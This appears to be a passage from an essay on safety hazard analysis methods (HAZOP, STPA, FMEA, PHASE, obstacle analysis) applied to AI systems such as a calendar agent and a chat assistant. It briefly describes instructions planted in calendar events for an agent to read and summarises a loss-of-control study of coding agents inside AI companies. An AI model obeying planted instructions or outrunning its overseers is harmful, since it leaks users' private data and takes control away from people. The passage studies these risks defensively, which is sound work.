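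For the robotic walker, Guiochet compared HAZOP-UML's results with a list of hazards from a workshop of robot experts and a safety analyst. HAZOP-UML found every hazard on the list and added others, such as the robot getting in the way of medical staff during an emergency. This is some evidence that guide words help find hazards that experts don't think of unaided. The comparison can't reveal hazards that both methods missed, and Guiochet accepts that no single technique finds them all.

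How useful a guide word is also depends on what it is applied to. The PHRIENDS analyst considered AS WELL AS for the contents of messages 71 times and found a meaning twice, but found 98 meanings in 112 attempts with OTHER THAN. AS WELL AS refers to extra content, and an email has much more room for that than an instruction to a robot arm.

### Guide words for machine learning

Like a language model, a program that learns to interpret images has no specification for each input. In *CV-HAZOP*, Zendel, Murschitz and colleagues addressed this by analysing the scene as well as the program. They followed information through seven locations, including light sources, objects and the camera's electronics, and described these with 52 attributes. They added guide words for space and time, such as CLOSE and BEHIND, which brought the total to 17. The 884 combinations of attribute and guide word produced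 947 entries because some had several meanings, though others, such as CLOSE applied to the electronics, had none. According to Zendel, Murschitz and Humenberger, the work took nine experts one year.

One entry pairs NO with the texture of an object, as in a blank wall. Stereo vision judges distance by matching points between the images from two cameras, and it has trouble with such a wall because every point looks the same. Zendel and colleagues judged 289 of the entries relevant to stereo vision. They looked for these hazards in three popular test datasets and found 34, 57 and 76 of them, so the best dataset covered about a quarter.

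They also ran six stereo programs on the images. On average, error rates in areas with a listed hazard were 1.05 to 2.23 times those for whole images, depending on the program and dataset, although one dataset lacked correct answers for many of the relevant areas. Few HAZOP studies test their lists against measured performance this way. Many of the listed hazards coincided with real errors, but the test can't show how many hazards the list lacks. *Analyzing Computer Vision Data* (Zendel, 2017) later applied an adapted checklist to five datasets and nine programs, and listed test cases that were still missing. By Zendel's 2023 dissertation, *Test data for dependable computer vision applications*, the checklist had more than 1,000 entries.

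*A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Conmy and colleagues, 2022) also examines how developers build the learned program and what happens inside it. Its method, HILLS, applies HAZOP at three levels. The paper's example is an underwater vehicle that uses a camera to find its dock. At the system level, NO paired with "action" means the vehicle drifts in the current, perhaps because the camera has stopped sending data. At the development level, a WRONG label on a training image makes the vehicle worse at recognising objects. Inside the model, an unsuitable setting can discard information from the image.

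HILLS redefines MORE and LESS as large and small amounts of data, and adds five guide words: WRONG, INVALID, INCOMPLETE, PERTURBED and INCAPABLE (for data that nobody can label). PERTURBED refers to data that an outside attacker has altered, so a HAZOP that uses it considers hostile people, as misuse cases do. INCOMPLETE largely repeats PART OF. WRONG works only where somebody knows the right answer. A person can check whether a photograph labelled "dock" shows a dock, but would find it much harder to say whether a letter of condolence is wrong. Qi and colleagues call the choice of guide words "arguably a quite subjective activity".

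Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), from the same research group, combine an extended HAZOP with fault trees (diagrams that trace an accident back to its causes) in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* to set numerical reliability targets for the learned parts of a system. For language models, *From nuclear safety to LLM security* (Gutfraind and Bier, 2025) recommends a catalogue of more than 100 strategies from other fields of engineering, and names HAZOP as one way to prompt analysts to think of what could go wrong. A designer who uses HAZOP this way still has to decide what the attributes of an email or a chatbot's answer are.

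### The calendar agent's email

SHARD analysts start with a system's outputs and work backwards, because an internal fault can do harm only by affecting an output. The calendar agent's outputs are its changes to events and its emails, so sending an email makes a good node. Suppose the designers state the intention that, within five minutes of moving a meeting, the agent sends the attendees one email giving the meeting's title, old time and new time. This fixes four attributes, which are the recipient, the content, the timing and the number of messages. Pairing them with the eleven guide words gives 44 cells, eight of which are completed in the table.

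| Cell | Deviation | Possible cause | Consequence | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number, NO | No email goes out | The email tool fails and the agent doesn't try again | Bob waits in an empty room at noon | Check that every change has a matching notice |
| Number, MORE | Bob gets a stream of notices | The agent runs after every edit to the calendar, including its own | Bob stops reading them | Ignore edits that the agent made |
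| Recipient, PART OF | Only some attendees get the email | The agent skips a group address | Half the team comes at noon | Compare the recipients with the guest list |
| Recipient, OTHER THAN | A different Bob gets the email | The agent guesses the address from a first name | An outsider learns of the meeting | Take addresses only from the event |
| Content, AS WELL AS | The email also gives the reason for the change | Polite notices often give a reason, and the agent has just read it | Bob learns of the user's medical treatment | Fill in a fixed template from the moved event |
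| Content, OTHER THAN | The email and the calendar give different times | The model gets a time zone wrong | Bob comes at the wrong hour | Copy the time from the calendar |
| Timing, LATE | The email arrives after noon | The mail server has a backlog | Bob has already made the trip | Alert the user if a notice is still waiting |
| Timing, BEFORE | The email goes out before the calendar changes | The agent calls its tools in the wrong order, and the change then fails | Bob and the user expect different times | Send the email only after the calendar confirms the change |

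Many of the other 36 cells are empty or repeat these. For example, EARLY, LATE, BEFORE and AFTER make sense only with timing, so their twelve cells under the other attributes are empty.

Applying the guide word AS WELL AS to an email's content reveals the leak of the medical appointment. An analyst working with misuse cases had to suspect this leak beforehand, but a HAZOP analyst can find it by filling in the worksheet, which already has a cell for what else an email might contain. The resulting requirement is nearly the same as the one from the misuse case of the curious colleague.

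The cell is easy to fill in for anyone who already knows about the clinic, so this example doesn't show how often a team without that knowledge would think of the leak. The result also depends on how the designers state the intention. If they had written that the email "explains the change", the reason would be part of the intention, and an email about the clinic would not be a deviation.

Some cells need a less literal reading. In HAZOP-UML, REVERSE can mean that a message's sender and receiver change places. For the agent's notices, this means considering what an attendee might send to the agent. If the calendar program stores guests' comments with an event, a guest could plant an instruction there for the agent to read. A team in a hurry might well leave this cell blank because REVERSE seems irrelevant to the notices.

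### One answer from the chat assistant

Suppose a parent asks the chat assistant how much paracetamol to give a two-year-old. The analyst writes a design intention for this question alone, because "answer the question" is too vague. The intention is that the answer gives the dose for the child's weight, the minimum gap between doses and the daily maximum.

The guide words NO, PART OF, OTHER THAN and BEFORE keep a clear meaning. The assistant might refuse to answer (NO), give the dose without the daily maximum (PART OF), give the adult dose (OTHER THAN), or name a dose before asking what the child weighs (BEFORE).

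MORE and LESS are harder to apply because the answer as a whole, unlike a dose in milligrams, has no clear scale. A longer answer may be safer because it includes a warning, or more dangerous because the parent stops reading before the warning. REVERSE has no meaning here because "how much" has no opposite. It would apply if the parent asked whether the child could take another dose now, because the assistant could say yes when the right answer was no.

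AS WELL AS still has a meaning, but it no longer separates good answers from bad ones. The assistant might add that some cold remedies also contain paracetamol. The parent didn't ask about this, but the addition could prevent an overdose. Any addition to the calendar agent's email is suspect because the intention lists everything the email may contain, but nobody can write such a list for every answer the assistant might give.

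The analyst would also have to start again with the next request. If another user asks for a limerick, PART OF might mean a missing line, and there is no daily maximum to leave out. *ARGOS* (2026), which is about robots that take open-ended instructions, makes a similar objection to robot hazard analyses that start from a fixed list of functions.

An analyst could try to recover the lost guide words by choosing attributes that most answers share, such as truth, confidence, tone and scope.

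| Attribute | MORE | LESS | REVERSE | What the analyst has to know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | No clear meaning | Some of the answer is false | The answer states the opposite of the facts | The facts |
| Confidence | The assistant presents a guess as certain | The assistant hedges a well-known fact | The assistant is sure of the guess and doubtful about the fact | How often such answers are right |
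| Tone | Sympathy turns into flattery | The reply to a bereaved user is curt | The reply mocks the user | Who the user is and how they feel |
| Scope | The answer covers things nobody asked about | The answer skips part of the question | No clear meaning | What the user needs |

The guide words apply best to confidence, because it has a scale. If the assistant says it is 90% sure of each of a hundred answers and only sixty are right, its confidence is too high by 30 percentage points. This can only be measured over a batch of answers. A single wrong answer given at 90% does not show overconfidence, since one in ten should be wrong. Truth is a suitable parameter for the question about paracetamol but not for the limerick. Tone and scope have no standard that holds for every user. For example, a joke that cheers up one patient may upset another.

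These attributes help an analyst ask better questions about an answer, but the analyst still needs a design intention to judge how much confidence or sympathy is too much.

### Objections and replies

Elhosary and Moselhi list HAZOP's focus on single events as one of its limitations. For example, an email sent to the wrong Bob is a nuisance if it contains only a title and two times, but if it also gives the reason for the change, an outsider learns about the clinic. In Pumfrey's account of the method, however, the team starts from one deviation but should consider other contributing factors when it works out the consequences. This relies on people who know which factors matter, because the team can't check every combination. The 44 cells for one email already form 946 pairs.

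Another objection is that a team can overlook a hazard that none of its guide words suggests. Guiochet replies that it doesn't matter which word leads to a hazard, as long as one of them does, and the repeated discoveries in the robot studies support this. Pumfrey adds that the chemical industry has refined its guide words over about thirty years and has great confidence in them when an experienced team uses them systematically. That confidence doesn't extend to words or attributes newly chosen for text. Pumfrey writes that even SHARD's own suggested deviations will "almost certainly exclude some which are possible".

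The method also depends heavily on the people who carry it out. Elhosary and Moselhi note that designers may not be objective enough to see the faults in their own designs, and that a study needs a trained leader. Pumfrey and another researcher spent some 300 hours on a computer-assisted braking system, analysing 73 deviations in nine flows of information. They made much more progress per hour together than when one of them worked alone and ran out of ideas or got lost in detail. Guiochet argues, however, that a single analyst can do most of the work if experts help to draw the diagrams and then review the results. This approach suits a robot with well-defined tasks better than a chat assistant, for which there may be little to draw beyond a question and an answer. *The Competence Shadow* (2026) cites research on whether language models could do the team's work.

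Leveson objects that guide words help least when the design intention is itself harmful. When the curious colleague requests a meeting for every hour of the week, the notices reveal the user's free hours even though each one follows the design intention. SHARD partly answers this objection by requiring analysts to check that the intended operation is safe before they apply any guide word. They compare the operation with the system's safety requirements, so the check works only if somebody has already written the relevant requirement, which the agent in this example lacks.

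## STPA and unsafe control actions

In STPA, a team agrees on the harms it wants to avoid, turns them into safety requirements and then looks for commands that could break those requirements. SHARD's check, by contrast, starts from safety requirements that already exist.

### Accidents without a broken part

Car ferries in Washington state once came to a standstill because rental cars could not drive off the boats. A local rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved with its engine off, as every car on a ferry does. Leveson and Thomas tell this story in the *STPA Handbook* because the device and the ferries both worked as their designers intended, but nobody had considered them together.

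Most older methods split a system into parts, examine how each part could fail and then combine the results. Leveson argues that this works only if the parts behave the same way together as they do alone. That was roughly true of electromechanical machines, but it often isn't true of systems that depend on software. Her alternative theory of accidents, STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), treats safety as a matter of control. People and machines have to keep a system's behaviour within safe limits, and accidents happen when their control is inadequate. The theory still covers broken parts, because a burst pipe or a dead battery can cause a loss of control.

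In STAMP, a controller is a person, program or organisation that gives commands to a process and receives feedback about it. Its control algorithm is how it chooses commands, and its process model is its picture of the state of the process. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) gives the example of a spacecraft lander whose legs vibrated as they unfolded, and whose computer received a signal that the craft had touched down. The computer's process model now wrongly showed the craft on the ground, so the computer switched off the thrusters in mid-air and the lander crashed. Leveson and Thomas describe the loss of the Mars Polar Lander in the same way. They add that false signals were normal for such sensitive sensors, but the software's requirements did not mention them.

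### The four steps on the calendar agent

In STPA's four steps, analysts define losses and hazards, model the control structure, identify unsafe control actions, and write loss scenarios. The calendar agent is small enough to analyze using all four steps.

The losses depend on what the stakeholders value. The agent's user values privacy, so one loss is that somebody learns something private about the user (L1). Everybody involved wants appointments to go ahead, so another is that people miss an appointment or waste time on it (L2). Leveson and Thomas advise against mentioning parts or causes at this stage, because a loss called "the email tool fails" would narrow the search too early. They suggest no more than about seven to ten hazards and rule out the word "unsafe" in describing them, because "the agent sends an unsafe email" doesn't specify which emails to prevent.

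Each hazard becomes a safety constraint when the analysts invert it.

| Hazard | Loss | Safety constraint |
|---|---|---|
| H1: Somebody receives details of an event to which they are not invited | L1 | Only people invited to an event may receive its details |
| H2: The calendar and the participants have different times for an event for more than five minutes | L2 | The calendar and the participants must agree on the time within five minutes of any change |
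| H3: Two of the user's events still clash when the first one starts | L2 | The user's events must not clash by the time the first one starts |

Inverting a hazard also helps test its wording. Without the five-minute allowance, H2 would give the constraint that the calendar and the participants must always agree. No system could meet this, because Bob has the old time for at least a few seconds after the agent moves the meeting.

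Leveson and Thomas also write constraints for what should happen after a hazard occurs. For example, if Bob still has the old time after five minutes, the system must detect this and alert the user. H1 has no equally good fallback, because nobody can make Bob forget what he has read.

The control structure is usually a diagram, with commands pointing down and feedback pointing up. The agent's fits in a small table.

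| Controller | Command | What it controls | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | Approve or refuse a change | The agent | The agent's proposal |
| Agent | Update event | The calendar | The list of events |
| Agent | Send email | The participants' plans | None |

Leveson and Thomas observe that drawing the control structure can be enough to expose a flaw, and this structure has two. The agent has no tool for reading email, so it can't learn that a notice has bounced or that Bob is busy at three. The user approves the new time without seeing the email that will announce it.

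In the third step, the analysts take each command and consider four ways in which it could lead to a hazard.

| Type | Update event | Send email |
|---|---|---|
| Not providing the command | The agent doesn't move the meeting after the user has approved the move (H3) | The agent sends no notice after moving a meeting (H2) |
| Providing the command | The agent moves the clinic appointment when the clinic still expects the user at noon (H2) | The agent emails Bob when the text mentions an event to which he is not invited (H1) |
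| Too early, too late or out of order | The agent moves a meeting after some participants have set off for it (H2) | The agent sends a notice before the calendar has accepted the change (H2) |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | Not applicable | Not applicable |

The last row is empty because it applies only to commands that have a duration, such as pressing a brake. Updating an event and sending an email both happen instantly.

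Every entry gives a context, because a command that was always unsafe would not be in the design. Moving the clinic appointment changes only the user's copy, because the agent has no control over the clinic's own diary, even though the move seems a reasonable way to resolve the clash. The context must describe the real situation, not what the agent believes it to be. "When the agent wrongly assumes that Bob is invited" is a possible cause, which belongs in the fourth step. An entry stays in the table even if a safeguard already exists, since the safeguard might not work.

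In STPA, the context of an unsafe control action can include earlier commands. This helps with a case that guide words miss, the colleague who requests a meeting for every hour of the week. The unsafe control action could be that the agent sends a notice when the same colleague has already received notices about most of that week. The analysts would still need to add a hazard about free hours, which they would do only if the user regards those hours as private.

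Leveson and Thomas call the four types "provably complete". This is plausible, since a controller either gives a command or doesn't, and a command it gives can be wrong in itself, in its timing or in its duration. But the types don't identify the contexts in which a command is unsafe. Everything that could be wrong with the wording of an email falls under "providing the command", much as SHARD's VALUE covers everything about a message's content. Leveson and Thomas divide this type further into commands that are too strong, too weak or in the wrong direction, but these categories fit braking commands better than text. HAZOP's guide word AS WELL AS points more directly to the leak of the medical appointment. An STPA analyst finds the leak through H1 if somebody listed privacy among the losses.

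In the fourth step, the analysts explain why each unsafe control action might occur. The causes can include a failure of the controller, a flawed control algorithm, a bad command from another controller or a wrong process model. A loss scenario for the leak could run as follows:

The user approves moving the meeting with Bob to three o'clock. The agent has read the details of both events, but nothing in the list shows who is allowed to know about the clinic. The agent therefore treats the medical appointment as a useful explanation for the change. It writes a polite email giving this reason, and nobody checks it before it goes out. Bob learns about the treatment even though the language model, the calendar and the email program all worked.

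To help prevent this scenario, the calendar could mark private events, or the agent could show the user each email before sending it. A separate program could also block emails that break the constraint, if engineers can write the constraint as code.

The analysts also look for cases where a safe command doesn't have its intended effect. For example, the agent might write a correct notice that the mail server rejects. With no feedback from the email program, the agent would carry on as if Bob knew about the change.

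The terms "control algorithm" and "process model" fit a language model only loosely. Engineers can read the rule a brake computer uses to decide when to brake. They can read the text that the calendar agent received, but not a rule by which it chose its words. They can therefore be confident about the parts of the loss scenario that describe the missing privacy label and the unchecked email, but its explanation of why the agent mentioned the clinic is partly a guess.

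### STPA-Sec and deliberate attack

STPA-Sec adapts STPA to deliberate attacks. *Systems thinking for safety and security* (Young and Leveson, 2013) shifts the focus of security analysis from threats to the wider structure that allowed a system to become vulnerable. The analyst starts with the losses to prevent, whoever might cause them.

Leveson and Thomas keep the control structure and the unsafe control actions the same and make a small addition to the fourth step, where the analysts also consider whether an adversary could forge, alter, block or read a command or a piece of feedback. The outsider's invitation with planted instructions is forged feedback, because it reaches the agent through the list of events. It leads to H1, as the polite email to Bob does, and the same constraint forbids both.

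With STPA, the analyst doesn't have to write separate requirements for accidents and attacks, or imagine an attacker before finding a hazard. However, an abuse case with a full attacker profile gives designers more information about how strong a safeguard has to be.

### FMEA and STPA on an image generator

Failure Mode and Effects Analysis (FMEA) is a much older method, which engineers have used since the 1940s. The analyst lists the functions of a system or the steps of a process, and then the ways each could go wrong, called failure modes. The analyst scores each failure mode from 1 to 10 on the severity of its effect, the likelihood of its cause and the difficulty of detecting it. Multiplying the scores gives a risk priority number, and the analyst deals with the failure modes with the highest numbers first.

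If an analyst scores a missing notice from the calendar agent 4 for severity, 5 for likelihood and 2 for difficulty of detection, its risk priority number is the product, 40. If the leak to Bob scores 8, 3 and 9, its number is 216, so it ranks first. But the analyst will score the leak only if they recognise it as a failure, and by some definitions the agent did its job. INCOSE slides from 2018 call such cases "unsafe but not unreliable" and assign them to STPA. They assign the opposite case, "unreliable but not unsafe", to FMEA. An agent that stops working on a day with no clashes would be an example.

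Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond the ML Model*, applied both methods to text-to-image models. To learn how people build and use these models, they held workshop sessions with 15 artists from six countries and interviewed eight industry experts. They then used each method to analyse three activities: preparing the training data, integrating the model into a product with filters, and a film-maker using that product to plan a video. Each of the six analyses took the lead author 10 to 12 hours.

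| Stage | FMEA failure modes | Example | STPA unsafe control actions | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preparing the data | 22 | A filter for foreign words also removes new English ones | 22 | One team tells another too late what to filter out |
| Building the product | 14 | The prompt filter rejects harmless requests | 16 | A new filter isn't ready when the product launches |
| Using the product | 11 | The film-maker picks an image that could harm some viewers | 9 | The client states the requirements late |

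New English words often come from marginalised groups, so a model trained on data with those words removed may serve artists from those groups badly. Rismani and colleagues found this problem with both methods and had not seen it discussed before.

STPA was better than FMEA at finding problems between teams. In the control structure for the finished product, for example, the product team receives no feedback from the filter that screens the generated images, so the team may set the model's limits badly. FMEA covered each step in a process thoroughly, but an analyst who examines one step at a time can easily overlook a late message between two teams.

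Each method produced 47 entries, but that doesn't make them equally good. An unsafe control action and a failure mode are different units, and Rismani and colleagues don't count how many problems the two lists share. The totals also depend on how much the analysts chose to cover. In the data stage, for example, they examined four of the six commands in the control structure. The same person led both analyses, so ideas from one could have carried over to the other. Rismani and colleagues call the study a proof of concept, and none of them had ten years of experience in safety engineering.

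They also left out the image model's internals because they found them hard to divide into components or draw as a control structure. Their results therefore concern the people, data and filters around the model.

### PHASE

Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, turned this kind of work into a guideline called PHASE (Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems), which they have since revised. They developed it by applying STPA to a Dutch warning system that uses linear regression to predict sepsis in premature babies, a Canadian program that learns by trial and error how much insulin to give a diabetic patient, and an image generator that artists use for storyboards.

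PHASE keeps the four steps of STPA but changes how analysts carry them out, partly to deal with the opacity of models. Developers told the researchers that they could see and control little of what a model learns, so a boundary drawn around the model alone would contain little that anyone could change. Analysts using PHASE instead draw the boundary around a process, such as choosing the training data or setting the threshold of a filter.

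Other changes deal with uncertain capability. In a traditional STPA, analysts assume that a system's abilities stay fixed, but a model's can change when developers retrain or update it, or when people find new uses for it. PHASE therefore adds loss scenarios in which the safeguards don't keep up with these changes. For instance, if the calendar agent's developers replaced its language model with one that writes longer and friendlier emails, a privacy check tuned to the old model might miss more leaks.

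Complex output requires the most judgement. The possible uses of an image generator are open-ended, and Rismani and colleagues found that "use of the demo" was too vague a boundary to show whether anybody could control a given hazard. They narrowed it to making and sharing one storyboard. Within that boundary, people could control the spread of false or harmful content through the prompts, the filters and the decision to publish. They also widened the losses beyond injury and poor performance to include harms such as lost privacy, creativity or diversity.

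The control structure also needs to be more flexible, because an AI system can change roles. The sepsis warning is advice if doctors can ignore it, but if the hospital requires them to act on it, the program is controlling the doctors. Similarly, a user who asks a chat assistant to shorten an essay controls the assistant, but if a parent gives a child whatever dose it recommends, the assistant controls the dose.

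In the sepsis case, an audit might find the warnings acceptably accurate, yet a baby could still die because a doctor misread one or trusted it too much. An analyst would have to study the doctor and the program together to find this hazard.

There is little evidence so far that PHASE finds more hazards than ordinary STPA. The lead author did the three analyses and checked the results against published research and with experts, but no other team analysed the same systems without the guideline. A pilot with graduate students helped improve the instructions. None of the three cases involves an AI agent, so a tool-using system like the calendar agent would be a new test.

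### Coding agents inside an AI company

In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) analysed an agent at a composite AI company that uses its own models to write code. They reconstructed the company from laws, research and documents that AI companies have published. They define loss of control as a state in which people can no longer reliably limit, check, undo or stop the AI's changes in time to prevent serious harm.

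The analysis lists six losses, including the loss of trade secrets and of human control over the company's code. Eight hazards could lead to these losses. One is that the safeguards don't match what the model can do. Inverting this hazard gives the constraint that safeguards must match or exceed the model's abilities at all times. If they don't, another constraint requires the company to detect the mismatch and then either improve the safeguards or restrict the model.

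The control structure has three controllers: an oversight team, a software engineer and the coding agent. Together they can issue seven commands, from which Carlucci and colleagues derive 22 unsafe control actions. In one, the oversight team stops the agent only after it has produced something harmful. The team may have recognised the danger in time but had to wait for an internal decision. In that case, everyone in the company followed the procedure, but it was too slow. As with the calendar agent, none of the 22 actions falls under "stopped too soon or applied too long".

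Their most concrete results come from a companion method called STECA (System-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis), which applies the same ideas to a written plan before anyone has a detailed design. They treated the published safety policies as such a plan and found about 50 gaps and open questions. Four important duties had no named owner:

- keeping the rules on the model's access to sensitive systems up to date
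- assessing catastrophic risk from the company's own use of its models
- pausing or restricting a model when confidence in it falls
- reporting safety incidents to the regulator

The documents also name somebody who may allow a model's temporary use inside the company before a full audit is complete, but nobody who may cut its use back. Carlucci and colleagues conclude that an outsider can't check whether the companies have such people. California law already requires two of the items, the assessment of catastrophic risk and regular summaries of it.

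Carlucci and colleagues rejected HAZOP because it assumes well-defined parts with a clear design intention and does not assume an adversary. The objection about design intentions is reasonable for a coding agent, which may get a different task every hour. It has less force for the calendar agent, whose emails have a purpose that a designer can state in one sentence. The objection about adversaries is weaker, since HILLS has a guide word for data that an attacker has altered. Carlucci and colleagues did not run HAZOP, so their study can't show what it would have found.

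They also found that STPA had to be supplemented to catch gradual change. A third method, the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), is used to study how ordinary variations in people's work can add up. For instance, a company might allow more and more exceptions to its rules while its reviewers face a growing volume of code. Each exception could be reasonable when granted, so an analyst who examines commands one at a time may find nothing wrong, even though all the safeguards could weaken together over several months.

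The results are possibilities to investigate. Carlucci and colleagues had no data on how any company works. A language model drafted about 250 loss scenarios, and a second model grouped them into broader types. The researchers acknowledge that other analysts would probably have drawn a different control structure and listed different hazards.

### A starting list for retrieval systems

Charnetzki and Pomales (2025) report in *Hazard Analysis for RAG-LLM Systems* that writing a sufficiently complete list of hazards from a "blank page" is very difficult and slow, even for experts in AI and in the field where people will use the system. They work at MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, and support the office that oversees developmental testing at the US Department of Defense.

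Charnetzki and Pomales propose a reference model for language models that use retrieval, where a program first searches a collection of documents and gives the relevant passages to the language model. In the reference model, a user enters a query, the system produces an output, the user acts on it and harm may follow. Charnetzki and Pomales applied STPA to risks from the existing literature to place six hazard scenarios along this chain of events. They then rated the scenarios for an invented case in which analysts use the system to study business competitors.

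| Scenario | Technical risk | Severity for the user's work |
|---|---|---|
| A malicious user obtains malicious content | High | Moderate |
| A user puts the system to an unauthorised use | Low | Moderate |
| A harmless query produces unacceptable content | Low | Low |
| Nobody notices an output of unacceptable quality | High | High |
| The user can't correct an output of unacceptable quality | Low | High |
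| The user relies on the system too much or too little | Moderate | Moderate |

A team can adapt the six scenarios to its own system by discussing a few questions about each. To judge whether bad output might go unnoticed, for example, the team considers whether the documents contradict one another and how users will recognise a good answer. AI specialists estimate the technical risk, and the people who will use the system estimate the severity. Each scenario also comes with suggested tests. Some need only published information about the model, which helps because testers often have limited access to it.

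The list is short enough for a busy programme manager to read, which was one of the aims, but its entries are so general that much of the analysis remains to be done. Like "unsafe email", "unacceptable content" doesn't specify what to prevent. The calendar agent's leak would fit under the entry for a harmless query that produces unacceptable content, but a team reading that entry would still have to think of medical appointments. A ready-made list can also draw attention away from hazards specific to one system. Charnetzki and Pomales say the reference model saves time and makes the analysis more complete, but they give no figures for either benefit.

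### No count of missed hazards

None of these studies measures coverage, the share of a system's real hazards that an analysis has listed. The 47 unsafe control actions for the image generator could be most of the ones that matter or a small fraction of them. Rismani and colleagues compared their findings with published research and news reports, which helped them identify new problems but could not reveal problems that both they and the earlier writers had missed. They acknowledge that validation is hard when analysts predict failures that haven't happened yet.

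Leveson makes a much stronger claim for STPA in general. She writes in the handbook that many evaluations have compared it with older methods, including FMEA and HAZOP, and that in all of them STPA found every scenario the older methods found and many more, at a much lower cost. In some cases, she says, there had been an accident the analysts didn't know about, and only STPA found its cause. Those cases are a good test because the right answer existed before the analysis began. For details, though, she refers readers to presentations at workshops devoted to her own method. Rismani and colleagues, a different group, got a less one-sided result in their image generator study. FMEA found as many items as STPA did, and they thought FMEA especially thorough on processes.

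The STPA studies also list what might go wrong but don't run the systems to see which hazards occur. Zendel and colleagues, by contrast, could compare their HAZOP checklist with the error rates of six programs. In *Exploring the Impact of Large Language Models on Safety-Critical Processes*, Zafar, Carella and Mata (2025) used STPA to examine the risks when engineers rely on language models in safety-critical work. They recommend training the engineers and validating the models' output, but add that only further empirical research can show how well these measures work.

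A more formal version of the fourth step may at least make some omissions easier to see. Thomas (2025), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, offers it partly for beginners who get stuck and partly as a way to review whether a set of scenarios is complete. As Carlucci and colleagues describe the approach, the analyst considers four situations for each unsafe control action:

1. The controller gives an unsafe command despite correct feedback.
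2. The controller gives an unsafe command because the feedback is wrong or late.
3. The controller gives the right command, but it doesn't reach the process properly.
4. The right command arrives, but the process doesn't respond as expected.

A reviewer of the calendar agent's analysis could see at once that the team had written no scenario for a notice that the mail server rejects. But the reviewer would see no gap if the team had filled in all four situations for a late email without considering what the email might reveal.

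## What it means for a list of hazards to be complete

A list of hazards is complete relative to a model of the system if the analysts have considered every case the model allows, such as all 44 cells of the HAZOP worksheet for the calendar agent's email. To be complete relative to the world, the list must include every hazard the real system has. Anyone can check a worksheet for blank cells, but reading a list doesn't show which real hazards are missing from it. Leveson and Thomas's claim that STPA's four types of unsafe control action are complete concerns only completeness relative to a model of control.

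Completeness relative to a model is still useful because it narrows down where a missing hazard can come from. If the analysts have covered the whole model correctly, any hazard they missed must involve something the model leaves out or misdescribes.

### Obstacles and domain knowledge

In 2000, van Lamsweerde and Letier turned this idea into a formal definition in *Handling Obstacles in Goal-Oriented Requirements Engineering*. In this branch of software engineering, engineers derive a system's requirements from the goals it serves. Van Lamsweerde and Letier argue that the first draft of a goal is usually too ideal. One of their examples is a meeting scheduler that relies on everybody to say when they are free, although some people rarely read their email.

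They call a condition that defeats a goal an obstacle. A hazard is an obstacle to a safety goal, and a threat is an obstacle to a security goal. Let G be the goal, let O be a statement of something that might go wrong, and let Dom be the domain knowledge, meaning everything the analysts take to be true of the world around the software. The symbol ⊨ means "logically entails". O is an obstacle to G if it meets two conditions:

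- {O, Dom} ⊨ ¬G. If O happens, then given the domain knowledge, the goal fails.
- {O, Dom} ⊭ false. O doesn't contradict the domain knowledge, so it could happen.

The consistency requirement rules out problems that can't occur. For example, an analyst might worry that a pressure alarm will stay silent when a device is starting up and running at the same time. This isn't an obstacle if the device can't be in both modes at once.

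A set of obstacles O₁ to Oₙ is complete if

{¬O₁, …, ¬Oₙ, Dom} ⊨ G.

A set of obstacles is complete if the domain knowledge implies that the goal is met whenever none of them occurs. Listing the single obstacle "the goal fails" satisfies this definition but is useless. A useful set has to be specific enough for somebody to prevent each obstacle in it. Van Lamsweerde and Letier recommend starting from goals that one person or program can be responsible for.

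Their example, based on a real aircraft incident, shows how much depends on Dom. A plane should be able to use reverse thrust whenever it is moving on the runway, and its software enables reverse thrust when the wheels are turning. The design therefore assumes that the wheels of a plane moving on the runway always turn. The analysts know that wheels can't turn if they are still retracted, blocked or sliding on a film of water, which gives three obstacles. But this set is complete only if the analysts also know that the wheels of a plane moving on the runway always turn when none of these problems is present.

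For the calendar agent, let the goal be that no private detail of an event reaches a non-attendee, meaning someone who is not on that event's guest list. The agent can act on the world only by sending emails and changing events, which suggests two obstacles:

- O₁: The agent emails a private detail of an event to a non-attendee.
- O₂: The agent writes a private detail of an event into another event that a non-attendee can see.

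Either one defeats the goal, given that people read their email and the events they share. Proving that the set is complete takes one more piece of domain knowledge:

- D₁: A private detail can reach a non-attendee only in an email from the agent or in an event that the agent has changed.

If a private detail reached a non-attendee, then by D₁ it came in an email or a changed event. The absence of O₁ rules out the email and the absence of O₂ rules out the event, so no private detail reaches a non-attendee.

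Almost everything that could go wrong is now a way for D₁ to be false. The calendar program might show the titles of events to the whole office by default. An attendee might gossip. The user might share a screen during a meeting with the calendar open. In each case the proof is still valid, but one of its premises is false, so the guarantee no longer holds. D₁ also becomes false as soon as the developers give the agent a fourth tool, for sending chat messages, even if the list of obstacles doesn't change.

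A language model adds a difficulty that the runway example doesn't have. Suppose the developers try to rule out O₁ with a filter that blocks any email repeating words from other calendar entries. They need to assume that an email can reveal an appointment only by repeating words from its entry. That holds for a program that copies fields into a template, but a language model can tell Bob that the user "has to see a doctor" without using any word from the title "STD treatment appointment".

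Analysts can also derive obstacles formally, by working backwards from ¬G through the domain knowledge to find conditions that would cause it. This method can't produce an obstacle that depends on a fact nobody has supplied, but it can help expose the gap. When a proof fails, the analysts can see which premise they need, and once D₁ is written down, a colleague may well object that people gossip. *Generating obstacle conditions for requirements completeness*, a later paper by Alrajeh, Kramer, van Lamsweerde and colleagues, describes the existing formal techniques as resource-intensive or limited in where they apply.

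### Anti-goals

An analyst who thinks only about accidents will dismiss some obstacles as too unlikely. *Elaborating Security Requirements by Construction of Intentional Anti-Models* (van Lamsweerde, 2004) gives the example of several planes crashing into adjacent buildings at almost the same time, which is hardly worth considering as an accident but much more likely if terrorists want it to happen. Similarly, someone is unlikely to request a meeting for every hour of a colleague's week by accident, but might do it deliberately.

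Van Lamsweerde therefore extends the method with anti-goals, which are the attacker's own goals. The analyst obtains the initial anti-goals by negating security goals, and can take those from standard patterns. The pattern for confidentiality is

¬Authorized(p, info) ⇒ ¬Knows(p, info),

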